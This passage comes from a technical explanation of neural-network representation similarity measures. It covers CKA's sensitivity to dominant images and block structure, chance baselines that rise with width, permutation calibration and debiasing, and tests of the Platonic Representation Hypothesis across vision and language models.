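In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) looked for the inputs responsible for the first component. When they projected each test image's activations onto it, most images had small projections, but some had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. They called these images dominant datapoints. The same images dominate throughout the block, which is why its layers share a first component. Networks without a block have no such group of images, and the images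 with the largest projections differ from layer to layer.

Dominant images look alike in simple ways. They had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different seed. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots.

To test the role of background colour, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network that responded to blue backgrounds, the solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The network that responded to white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. So the component reflects a real property of the images, but the seed influences which property.

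The decisive experiment left the dominant images out when computing CKA, without changing the networks. Leaving out the top 10%, or 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, made the block vanish in all three of the 164-layer networks examined. In one of them, leaving out 1%, or 100 images, was enough.

Changing the test set can also change the heatmap. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still showed their block when tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, but their heatmaps were significantly different on Patch Camelyon. A block in a heatmap therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network.

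### The block during training

The block forms early in training. In a 110-layer ResNet, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Some structure was visible in the heatmap by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data), and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300.

The block's representations take much longer to settle. Nguyen and colleagues compared the network at different epochs with its final version and found that the block's representations differed considerably, especially in the first half of training. The dominant images changed too. In a 164-layer network, the projection of one image that was dominant at the end of training collapsed at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's representations were also very different from the final ones. Two heatmaps can therefore look the same even when the layers they compare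 respond most strongly to different images.

Several changes to training weaken the block or remove it:

- Penalising any layer whose first component explains more than 20% of the variance removed it.
- Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network during training, removed it at every size tested.
- Starting from a pretrained network reduced it, but the largest network still had a visible block.
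- Randomly altering the colours of training images reduced it, as did using batches of 16 images instead of 128.

The penalty on the first component raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points when networks were trained on 6% of CIFAR-10. A network therefore doesn't need the block to perform well. The penalty may have helped in other ways, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, so it's less clear that the block is harmful.

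The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining also increased the CKA similarity between networks trained from different seeds. The dominant images may have obscured existing agreement between seeds, but the training changes could also have created some of it.

### Why a few inputs can determine the score

Linear CKA compares two tables of inner products, and long activation vectors have large inner products. If two images have activations that point in the same direction and are ten times as long as usual in both layers, their entry in each table is about 100 times the squared length of an ordinary activation. CKA multiplies matching entries of the two tables, so the score effectively depends on the fourth power of length, and this pair counts about 10,000 times as much as an ordinary pair could.

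A made-up layer shows what this does to a comparison. It has 101 uncorrelated directions and sees 10,000 images. A hundred of the directions, all with the same variance, carry ordinary image content, and activations along them have a typical length of r. The last direction responds to blue backgrounds and pushes 100 images, or 1% of the total, a distance of 10r away from the rest. The variance along this direction is

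0.01 × 0.99 × (10r)² = 0.99r²

compared with r² for the other hundred combined. So 1% of the images are enough to give one direction half of the variance. The layer's effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio (Σλ)² / Σλ², falls from 100 to 4.

Now compare this layer with two others. One is from the same network. It pushes away the same blue images, but its other hundred directions are unrelated to the first layer's. The other is from a different seed. It has the same hundred ordinary directions, but pushes away 100 images with white backgrounds instead. Ignoring chance correlations in the ordinary directions, the scores are:

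| Compared with the first layer | Linear CKA | Mean CCA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mutual kNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network: only the blue images in common | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.002 |
| Other seed: everything in common except the dominant images | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

(Mutual kNN uses Euclidean distance here.)

CKA rates the pair of layers that shares only the one strong direction as more similar, while CCA gives the higher score to the pair that shares only the hundred weak ones. Procrustes distance puts both pairs about halfway between a perfect fit and no fit, since each pair shares about half of its variance. Mutual kNN agrees with CCA because most images are ordinary, and the neighbours of ordinary images depend on the weak directions.

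Real networks are less extreme than this example, because skip connections carry much of the ordinary content from one layer to the next. But the example reproduces both puzzling results, a high score within a network and a low one between seeds, and 1% of the images cause both. The single distant input in the earlier five-input example raised CKA in the same way.

### What happens when some points move

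Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general result about this sensitivity. Take a centered representation X and make a copy X′. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the points where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and X′ approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² × √D

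Here m is the average of the points that stayed, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the points, and D is the effective dimension of X. The direction of the move doesn't matter.

Moving a single outlier is a special case with ρ = 1/n, because CKA subtracts the mean, which makes moving every point except one equivalent to moving that one point the opposite way. With 10,000 points, an effective dimension of 25 and an outlier that started at a typical length, the limit of CKA is 5/9,999, or about 0.0005. That value indicates almost no similarity, even though the two representations agree exactly on 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs.

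Moving half the points can also lower CKA. Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away from the other, which preserves all the distances within each cube. Linear CKA between the original and modified points quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell, except at the smallest kernel width, which was also the least accurate RBF setting in the layer-identification test.

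They then tried this on a real layer, the last one before the output of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved some of the points in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA between the original and altered versions fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier could still classify both with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the point for a single image also lowered CKA, but that point had to move very far.

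Strong random noise can suppress CKA even without outliers. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a bound on the CKA between a representation and a copy of it with such noise added. If the original has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA is at most on the order of √(k/P), even though the copy still contains the original. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

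Davari and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the block's sensitivity to dominant images. It applies most directly to comparisons between seeds, where each network displaces images that the other doesn't, and CKA falls. It doesn't cover comparisons within a single block, where the layers displace the same images and CKA rises, although displaced images are the cause in both cases.

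### Changing the heatmap without changing the accuracy

Davari and colleagues also trained networks to produce heatmaps of their choice. They continued training an already trained network to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA between each pair of layers close to a target.

| Network | Target for the heatmap | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
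| Small convolutional network | First and last layers alike | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| Small convolutional network | All layers alike | 85.9 | 85.5 |
| Small convolutional network | All layers different | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| Vision Transformer | First and last blocks alike | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Vision Transformer | All blocks alike | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| Vision Transformer | All blocks different | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-34, 2× width | Heatmap of a 1× network | 93.9 | 93.3 |
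| ResNet-34, 4× width | Heatmap of a 1× network | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| ResNet-34, 5× width | Heatmap of a 1× network | 93.7 | 93.2 |

(The Vision Transformer's "blocks" are its building units, unrelated to the block structure.)

With one exception, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The features typical of wide networks disappeared from the ResNet heatmaps, which became almost identical to the thin network's. They still resembled the thin network's heatmap on Patch Camelyon images, which were not used in training. Davari and colleagues also made the small network's heatmap look like a Christmas tree and a goblin while keeping accuracy at 85.3% or higher.

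The small network made all its layers alike by pushing a subset of images from one class away from the rest, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. Ordinary training produces a similar arrangement in large networks.

Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, as the BERT models fine-tuned from different seeds showed. Davari and colleagues therefore tested the small network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The original averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the modified versions scored between 65.5% and 66.0%. This is reassuring, but corrupted images are only one kind of unfamiliar input.

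These experiments show that a network's heatmap can't be inferred from its accuracy, or the reverse. They don't show that heatmaps of ordinary networks are wrong, since the extra training changed the activations and CKA detected the change. Davari and colleagues say that some of the transformations they studied may not arise in many applications, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general. They recommend using several measures, particularly when researchers don't know or control how a model was trained.

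A high CKA can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one that was untrained. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA with each other, but their filters looked very different, and linear probes showed that the layers were not equally useful for classifying images.

### Is the block an artifact of CKA?

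Few published comparisons test the block with other similarity measures. In the closest one, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) recomputed the heatmaps using CKA with different kernels, the functions that score how alike two inputs are. They tried a cosine kernel, which ignores the length of activation vectors, and RBF kernels of six widths. The heatmaps were similar across kernels for small networks but differed considerably for wide and deep ones, where the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks.

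The dominant images affected each kernel differently. With the linear kernel, similarities among dominant images outweigh all others. With the cosine kernel, dominant images form one group and ordinary images another. With the RBF kernel, a dominant image is unlike every other image, including other dominant ones, because their lengths differ so much. Once Nguyen and colleagues removed the dominant images, no kernel showed a large block.

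These are still versions of CKA. A heatmap based on Procrustes distance or CCA would be more informative. The made-up layer suggests that the block would be weaker with Procrustes distance and could vanish with CCA. Switching to mutual kNN wouldn't automatically solve the problem of outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) reports a test in which a single strong outlier drove mutual kNN to nearly zero when dot products determined the neighbours, because the outlier had extreme dot products with the whole dataset. With Euclidean distance, the score stayed near 1.

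The block could reasonably be called an artifact, because it is strongest with one kernel and can disappear when 1% of the inputs are removed. But much of the evidence for the underlying effect doesn't involve CKA. Direct measurements of the first component's share of the variance, the length of the activations and the response to solid colours show that large networks have a dominant direction that reflects a simple property such as background colour. A similarity measure that didn't detect this would miss a real property of the networks.

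The better explanation is that the direction is real but was mistaken for near-identity between layers. The same images are dominant across the layers. On the other images, CKA shows no block, and the ReLU test shows that the layers still transform their inputs. Ding and colleagues' component-deletion test on BERT also showed that CKA is insensitive to weaker directions.

Whether the layers are redundant is a separate question, and the original paper may have been partly right about it. Units in the middle stage can be removed with little loss of accuracy, and probe accuracy improves little from the start of the block to the end. Neither result depends on CKA. The clarity of the block in the heatmap also appears to be linked to the effect of deleting units, so the heatmap may be a quick way to guess which networks have units to spare. Finding out whether a particular unit can be removed safely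 still requires removing it and testing the network.

The claim about convergence between seeds is weaker than it first looked, because a low CKA between two blocks could mean that the networks represent images differently in general, or only that one responds strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white. Excluding the dominant images of both networks and comparing the seeds again would help distinguish these explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues' exclusion experiments only compared layers within a single network.

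Comparing the networks' predictions avoids the problem. In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained 100 ResNets with 62 layers and 100 with 14 layers and twice the width. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 94.1% for both groups, but which images they got right differed much more between the two groups than between groups of the same design. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, wide and deep networks with similar overall accuracy differed significantly on 419 classes. The differences were small. Wide networks were right 74.9% of the time on buildings and landscape features, compared with 74.6% for deep networks. On consumer goods, deep networks were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 72.1% for wide ones.

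## Why can larger networks score as more similar when they share nothing?

The blocks in wide ResNets suggested that large networks trained from different seeds agree less than small ones do. But Morcos, Raghu and Bengio had reported in 2018, in the paper that introduced PWCCA, that wider networks learn more similar representations, and Kornblith and colleagues had found the same with linear CKA in 2019. Rising scores alone don't show that networks converge as they grow, because PWCCA and CKA can both rise with width even when two representations are unrelated.

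In the CKA experiment, Kornblith and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with the same sequence of layers but different numbers of channels per layer. (A channel is one filter applied at every position in the image.) On the CIFAR-10 test set, they compared ten networks both with others of the same width and with the widest ones. In both comparisons, CKA rose toward 1 as width increased, and it levelled off at fewer channels in earlier layers than in later ones. Networks were generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest networks.

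### Where the chance score comes from

Over n inputs, the correlation between two neurons from unrelated networks is rarely exactly zero, and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). This is tiny for one pair, but the numerator of linear CKA adds up a squared term for every pair. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that for two unrelated layers, each with d uncorrelated neurons of unit variance, the sum of squared covariances is d²/(n − 1) on average. The denominator grows more slowly, so the score rises with d.

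Shuffling the inputs of one network gives a more general formula. Let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of inner products, and let tr K be the sum of K's diagonal entries. Because every column of X and Y has mean zero, the entries of each table sum to zero.

1. Averaged over all shuffles, each diagonal entry of L becomes tr L / n. Each off-diagonal entry becomes −tr L / (n(n − 1)), since the whole table must still sum to zero.
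2. Multiply the averaged table by K, entry by entry, and add up the products. The diagonal contributes tr K · tr L / n. The off-diagonal entries of K sum to −tr K, so they contribute tr K · tr L / (n(n − 1)). The total is tr K · tr L / (n − 1).
3. Divide by the denominator of CKA, ‖K‖ · ‖L‖, which shuffling doesn't change.

The result, which Shi and colleagues state for linear CKA and which statisticians already knew for an equivalent older measure, is

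chance baseline of linear CKA = √(D(X) · D(Y)) / (n − 1)

where D is the effective dimension of a representation, measured by the participation ratio:

D = (tr K)² / ‖K‖² = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here λ₁, λ₂, … are proportional to the variances of the principal components. If k components have equal variance and the rest have none, D is k. If one component has nearly all the variance, D is close to 1. D cannot exceed the number of neurons or n − 1.

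The earlier example layer, with ten strong directions (variance 100) and ninety weak ones (variance 1), has 100 neurons but an effective dimension of 11.9. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers like this have a CKA baseline of 0.012, compared with 0.10 for mean squared CCA. The CKA baseline is lower because it depends on how evenly the variance is spread, rather than on the number of neurons as the CCA baseline does.

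The baseline for mutual kNN, k/(n − 1), depends only on k and n, which the experimenter chooses. Wide and narrow networks therefore have the same baseline as long as k and n stay fixed.

### How large the baseline can get

Suppose each layer consists of d independent Gaussian features with equal variance. A finite sample never spreads the variance perfectly evenly, so the effective dimension measured on n inputs is about nd/(n + d), somewhat less than d. The CKA baseline is then about d/(d + n). For n = 1,024:

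| Neurons per layer | Measured effective dimension | Chance baseline of linear CKA | Linear CKA if the true value is 0.25 | Chance baseline of mutual kNN (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 205 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 819 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.0098 |

Two layers with 4,096 neurons each can thus share nothing and still have a CKA of 0.80.

The fourth column covers the more realistic case where two networks share something. "True value" means the CKA one would get with unlimited inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that for Gaussian layers with a fixed amount of shared signal, measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value is. At intermediate widths the score is roughly

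measured CKA ≈ b + (1 − b) × true CKA

where b is the chance baseline. Showing that two networks have *something* in common therefore doesn't solve the problem. A rise from 0.40 to 0.85 across three widths would look like strong convergence, although the underlying similarity is 0.25 throughout.

Real layers usually have a lower effective dimension than their width, so their baseline can't be determined from the number of neurons alone. If one principal component holds half the variance, the effective dimension is at most 4, which puts the baseline below 0.004 with 1,024 inputs. In wide ResNets with block structure, the first component explains most of the variance, so widening a network can lower its CKA baseline.

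In some families of pretrained networks, width raises the baseline similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compared the last layers of models within two families of vision Transformers, DINOv2 and AugReg. The upper range of the scores from shuffled inputs grew with the combined width of the two models being compared, with a correlation of 0.88. Every comparison used the same 1,024 images, so sample size can't explain the increase.

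Other measures respond to width differently. In the same paper's tests on unrelated random data:

- Procrustes similarity rose with width, much like CKA.
- PWCCA approached its maximum once there were about as many neurons as inputs.
- Mean CCA peaked at that point and then fell.
- SVCCA hardly changed, because this version first reduced each representation to a fixed, small number of dimensions.
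- Rank correlation between the two tables of pairwise distances stayed near zero.

Mean CCA falls because, with n inputs, at most n − 1 canonical correlations can differ from zero, and the measure averages these over a growing number of neurons. This lowers the score for identical representations as well as unrelated ones, so the fall doesn't mean that the measure is working again.

### Searching over layers

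Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks should match, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs, and the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected maximum would rise from about 2.6 to about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean.

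This effect is small. For debiased CKA, Shi and colleagues give the standard deviation over shuffles as √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Going from 12 to 48 layers would therefore add only about 0.001 to the maximum. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, which further reduces the effective number of comparisons.

Depth can matter much more when the layers have different baselines. With 1,024 inputs, a pair of layers with an effective dimension of 20 has a CKA baseline of 0.02, and a pair with an effective dimension of 400 has a baseline of 0.39. Taking the maximum over pairs tends to select the second pair even if the layers in each pair share nothing, and a deeper network has more chances to contain a layer with a high baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* similarly describes the depth effect as operating on top of the width effect.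 For mutual kNN, every pair of layers has the same baseline, so depth has only the small effect of searching over more pairs.

The same paper tested depth with synthetic networks whose layers were independent Gaussian noise, with eight times as many neurons as inputs. At that ratio, the CKA baseline is about 0.89. The layer maximum was higher in 128-layer networks than in 2-layer ones. Because shuffled scores vary little, the increase was probably small compared with the baseline.

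### Two ways to remove the chance score

Permutation calibration, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes, works with any measure that has a known maximum. One shuffles the inputs of one network, recomputes the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of the results exceed, counting the real score among them. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

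calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any negative result becomes zero. This nearly inverts the relation between measured and true CKA given above, since τ lies just above b. In the table, it would turn 0.40, 0.63 and 0.85 back into about 0.25.

The method did well on synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 inputs, 128 to 2,048 dimensions, and either Gaussian noise or noise that produces more extreme values. For unrelated representations, raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero and the false-positive rate did not exceed the intended 5%. When the representations shared a signal, the method's detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In a further test where noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

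For a layer maximum, one has to repeat the search inside each shuffle, using the same shuffled order for every layer of the network. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough. Each unrelated pair has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, so with four independent pairs the chance that at least one does is up to 19%, and with the 16,384 pairs from two 128-layer networks it could be almost certain. In the synthetic depth test, the separately calibrated maximum still rose with depth, while repeating the search removed the rise. (Calibrating a maximum can also remove a real trend, which matters for comparisons of vision and language models.)

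Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several words from each sentence, free shuffling breaks up similarities within the groups as well as the pairing between networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends restricted shuffles that preserve the groups.

Debiased CKA instead directly removes the bias, which comes from the diagonals of the two tables. In a Gaussian layer with d neurons and unit variance, diagonal entries are about d, while off-diagonal entries are typically about √d. As d grows, both tables look more like multiples of the identity matrix, and ordinary CKA counts this as agreement.

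Let K° and L° be the tables before centering, with their diagonals set to zero. Let rᵢ be the sum of row i and s the sum of all entries. The unbiased estimate of their agreement is

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ K°ᵢⱼ L°ᵢⱼ + s(K°) s(L°) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ rᵢ(K°) rᵢ(L°) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The first term compares how the networks relate different inputs, and the other two take the place of centering without bringing the diagonal back. Because the chance baseline is now zero, individual scores can be slightly negative.

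Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe proposed this correction for comparing biological and artificial networks in 2024. In synthetic tests with 1,024 inputs, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the corrected scores closely matched those from permutation-calibrated CKA. Unlike the correction, calibration can also be applied to measures such as Procrustes distance or PWCCA.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues proposed another estimator in 2025, intended for data where both the inputs and the neurons are sparse samples. In the same tests, it stayed near its maximum at every width when there was a shared signal, far above the other two, and varied widely around zero when there was none. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* attributes this to the estimator correcting for dependence between neurons when the synthetic neurons were independent. The high score may also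 reflect the similarity of the larger populations the neurons came from, because with unlimited neurons of the same kind, the independent noise would average out and leave mostly the shared signal. The right correction therefore depends on whether one wants to compare the recorded neurons or those larger populations.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Shuffling and debiasing remove agreement that doesn't depend on the correct pairing of inputs, but not agreement that comes from showing both networks the same images. Two similar photographs often produce similar activations in any network, even an untrained one, so two networks can score as similar without either having learned anything.

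A random linear layer shows how this interacts with width. Suppose two layers with d neurons each receive the same inputs through independent Gaussian weights, and the inputs have an effective dimension of q. With many inputs, linear CKA between the layers is about

d / (d + q + 1)

The inner product between two inputs is a sum over neurons. With more randomly chosen neurons, the sum depends less on which ones were chosen, so both layers come closer to reproducing the similarities between the raw inputs. For q = 10:

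| Neurons in the random layer | CKA with another layer of the same width | CKA with an extremely wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

CKA rises towards 1 with width, although nothing has been trained, because the wide layers represent the inputs in nearly the same way. The rise isn't an estimation error. With 10,000 inputs, the chance baseline for the 100-neuron layers is only about 0.001, so debiasing or calibration would leave their score at about 0.90.

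One test in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* seems to contradict this. When the same Gaussian inputs went through independent random networks, raw CKA rose with width but calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The formula suggests that, for linear layers, this can happen only if the inputs have far more effective dimensions than the layers have neurons. Photographs are unlikely to have that many, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the test doesn't show that calibration removes similarity inherited from real images.

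Cui, Kumar and colleagues proposed a regression-based correction for this in 2022. Roughly, the method predicts each network's table of similarities from the similarities between the raw inputs, subtracts the prediction, and compares only what remains. For the random layers above, the remainders would be unrelated and the score would fall to about zero.

Two trained networks may both preserve some of the similarity between images because it helps them classify, and regressing out input similarity would remove that agreement too. The regression can also miss inherited similarity that the chosen description of the inputs doesn't capture. For instance, two untrained convolutional networks might both respond to texture in a way that pixel-by-pixel similarity doesn't predict. Comparing untrained networks of the same design is a useful second check because it includes the architecture's effect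 on the inputs before any learning.

Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resembled each other much more than they resembled untrained ones, so shared inputs can't explain all of the similarity. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 were similar only in their early layers. Those layers may learn features that are useful for both datasets, or their representations may stay closer to the pixels.

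### Do the width findings survive?

In the CKA experiment, chance agreement probably explains little of the rise towards 1. The baseline depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is smaller than its number of neurons because neurons at neighbouring positions are correlated. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels, so if each channel at each position counts as a neuron, the first layers have 1,024 neurons per channel, and ten channels are enough to exceed the 10,000 test images. But even a baseline of 0.10 would require an effective dimension of about 1,000. In the layer that averages each channel over the whole image, the effective dimension can't exceed the number of channels, so a thousand channels couldn't raise the baseline above about 0.10. Kornblith and colleagues don't report effective dimensions, so the baseline in the other layers is unknown.

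The comparison with the widest networks also suggests that the finding is partly real. If random sampling of neurons explained everything, a narrow network would be more similar to a very wide one than to another narrow one, as in the table of random layers. The chance baseline depends on the effective dimensions of both networks, so it predicts the same order if effective dimension grows with width. The results were generally in the opposite order, so width seems to change what these networks learn as well as how precisely their neurons sample it. Sampling and the chance baseline could still have contributed to the rise. Debiasing wouldn't separate inherited from learned similarity. Kornblith and colleagues also compared untrained networks, but at different depths rather than different widths.

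The PWCCA finding is harder to defend without knowing its baseline, because PWCCA approaches its maximum for unrelated data as the number of neurons approaches the number of inputs. The agreement between the two studies is only weak confirmation, because both measures can rise with width by chance.

The low CKA between the blocks of wide ResNets also conflicts with the finding that wider networks score as more similar on CKA. Both results could be correct, since dominant images may lower the score in the ResNets, but together they show that the finding does not hold for wider networks in general.

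The calibration experiments in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used other networks, so they don't settle either width finding. A rerun of the width experiments would settle both if it included the shuffled baseline and the similarity of untrained networks at every width, with and without the dominant images. The shuffling would add little computing time, since 200 shuffles for linear CKA on 1,024 inputs took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old consumer graphics card.

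## Do vision and language models grow more alike as they get larger?

The width experiments compared networks of similar design trained on the same photographs. Huh and colleagues go much further in The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, claiming that even networks trained on different media are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their most striking evidence is that as language models improve, the inputs they place close together increasingly match those that vision models place close together. When a later study corrected this comparison for chance, the trend remained in measures that count shared neighbours but mostly disappeared in measures that use all the distances between inputs.

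### What the hypothesis predicts

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that good enough models recover the statistics of the reality that produces them.

Huh and colleagues make this precise for an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event has exactly one image and exactly one text. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. If it does this as well as possible, the inner product of its representations of observations a and b is

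⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with probability 0.02, the ratio P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) is 2, so they co-occur twice as often as they would if they were independent. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.69. Because each event has one image and one text, these probabilities are the same for images and text. A learner that sees only images and one that sees only text should therefore end up with the same table of inner products, up to a constant.

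Centering removes the constant, so two such learners would have a linear CKA of exactly 1 and share every nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that the claim covers all distances but rests on evidence about neighbours.

Real images and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that a more careful version of the hypothesis would limit how closely two models can align, based on the information their inputs share and the models' capacity. That version is more plausible but harder to test, because nobody knows what the limit is.

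They expect larger models to come closer to the shared representation for three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions.

### Vision models compared with each other

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a dataset of pictures of places, using mutual kNN with k = 10. To measure competence, they trained linear classifiers on each model's representations for 19 image tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other than models that solved fewer.

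Chance can't explain this, because the chance baseline for mutual kNN was 10/999, or about 0.01, for every pair. The choice of models is a bigger concern. Of the 78 models, 60 are ResNets trained with contrastive objectives, most of them on a mix of realistic and synthetic image collections, 17 are vision Transformers, and one is an untrained ResNet. If the strong models are mostly Transformers and the weak ones mostly ResNets trained on unusual images, then architecture and training data change along with competence. The comparison would then show that strong models resemble each other, but not that competence is the reason.

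### Vision models compared with language models

The second comparison needs inputs that exist as both images and text, so Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They then used mutual kNN, again with k = 10, to compare each image's neighbours in the vision model with its caption's neighbours in the language model.

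The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. The vision models were Transformers of several sizes, trained in five ways:

- classifying images from ImageNet-21K, a large labelled collection
- filling in hidden parts of images (MAE)
- learning from images without labels (DINOv2)
- matching images with captions (CLIP)
- matching images with captions, then classifying ImageNet images (fine-tuned CLIP)

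Language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned better with language models. CLIP had the highest scores, as expected of a model that learned from captions, and fine-tuning it on classification lowered them. Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

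The highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours on average. With shuffled captions, they would share about 0.1. The highest score is therefore far above chance but far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or reflects major differences.

To get this number, Huh and colleagues scaled each representation to unit length, cut off activations above the 95th percentile because Transformers produce a few extreme values, and took the highest score across layers. They also averaged the language model's activations over all the words of a caption. When they used only the last token instead, they found no strong alignment, so the result depends on more than the similarity measure. The last token may simply be a poor summary of a caption, since prompting the model to describe the image and then taking the last token gave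 a trend similar to averaging.

### What happened with CKA

Huh and colleagues tried CKA before mutual kNN. In an appendix, they report that CKA showed "a very weak trend of alignment between models", even among models of the same medium. They then used a hybrid measure, CKNNA, to see how the trend depends on the distance between inputs. CKNNA computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both networks. It becomes ordinary CKA when k is as large as the dataset, and behaves much like mutual kNN when k is small. The trend between vision and language models was clear at small k and less conclusive at large k.

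So the original paper already contained a warning that the trend depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues had a reason for preferring neighbours, but they settled on mutual kNN after seeing the CKA results, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than if they had chosen the measure in advance. Testing new data with the same measure would address this, and the video comparison below partly does so.

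### Calibrating a layer maximum

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the vision-language comparison on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, using the same three families of language models and five kinds of vision models, for a total of 204 model pairs. The representations had between 192 and 8,192 dimensions, so the chance baseline of CKA could differ a lot between small and large models. They therefore applied permutation calibration to the maximum score across layers. For each shuffle, they put the captions in the same new order in every layer and searched the layers again for the highest score. With 500 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 476th smallest of the 501 maxima, including the one from the unshuffled data. They then rescaled the scores so that τ became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 1.

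Using the same shuffled order for all layers matters because neighbouring layers resemble each other, and their chance scores tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling each layer separately would make these scores more nearly independent, which would usually raise their maximum and make τ too high.

The effect on a trend depends on how τ changes with model size. Here is a made-up example with a small and a large language model, each compared with the same vision model:

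| Measure | Language model | Raw maximum | Threshold τ | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Small | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Linear CKA | Large | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mutual kNN | Small | 0.100 | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| Mutual kNN | Large | 0.160 | 0.013 | 0.149 |

The correction shrinks the rise in CKA from 0.20 to 0.02, because the threshold rose too, but it barely changes the results for mutual kNN. If the inputs contribute independently, shuffled mutual kNN scores vary by only about 0.001 around their baseline, so even the maximum over thousands of layer pairs stays close to 0.01.

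### What calibration did to the trend

Gröger, Wen and Brbić measured each size trend by correlating the similarity score with the language model's capability rank across model pairs.

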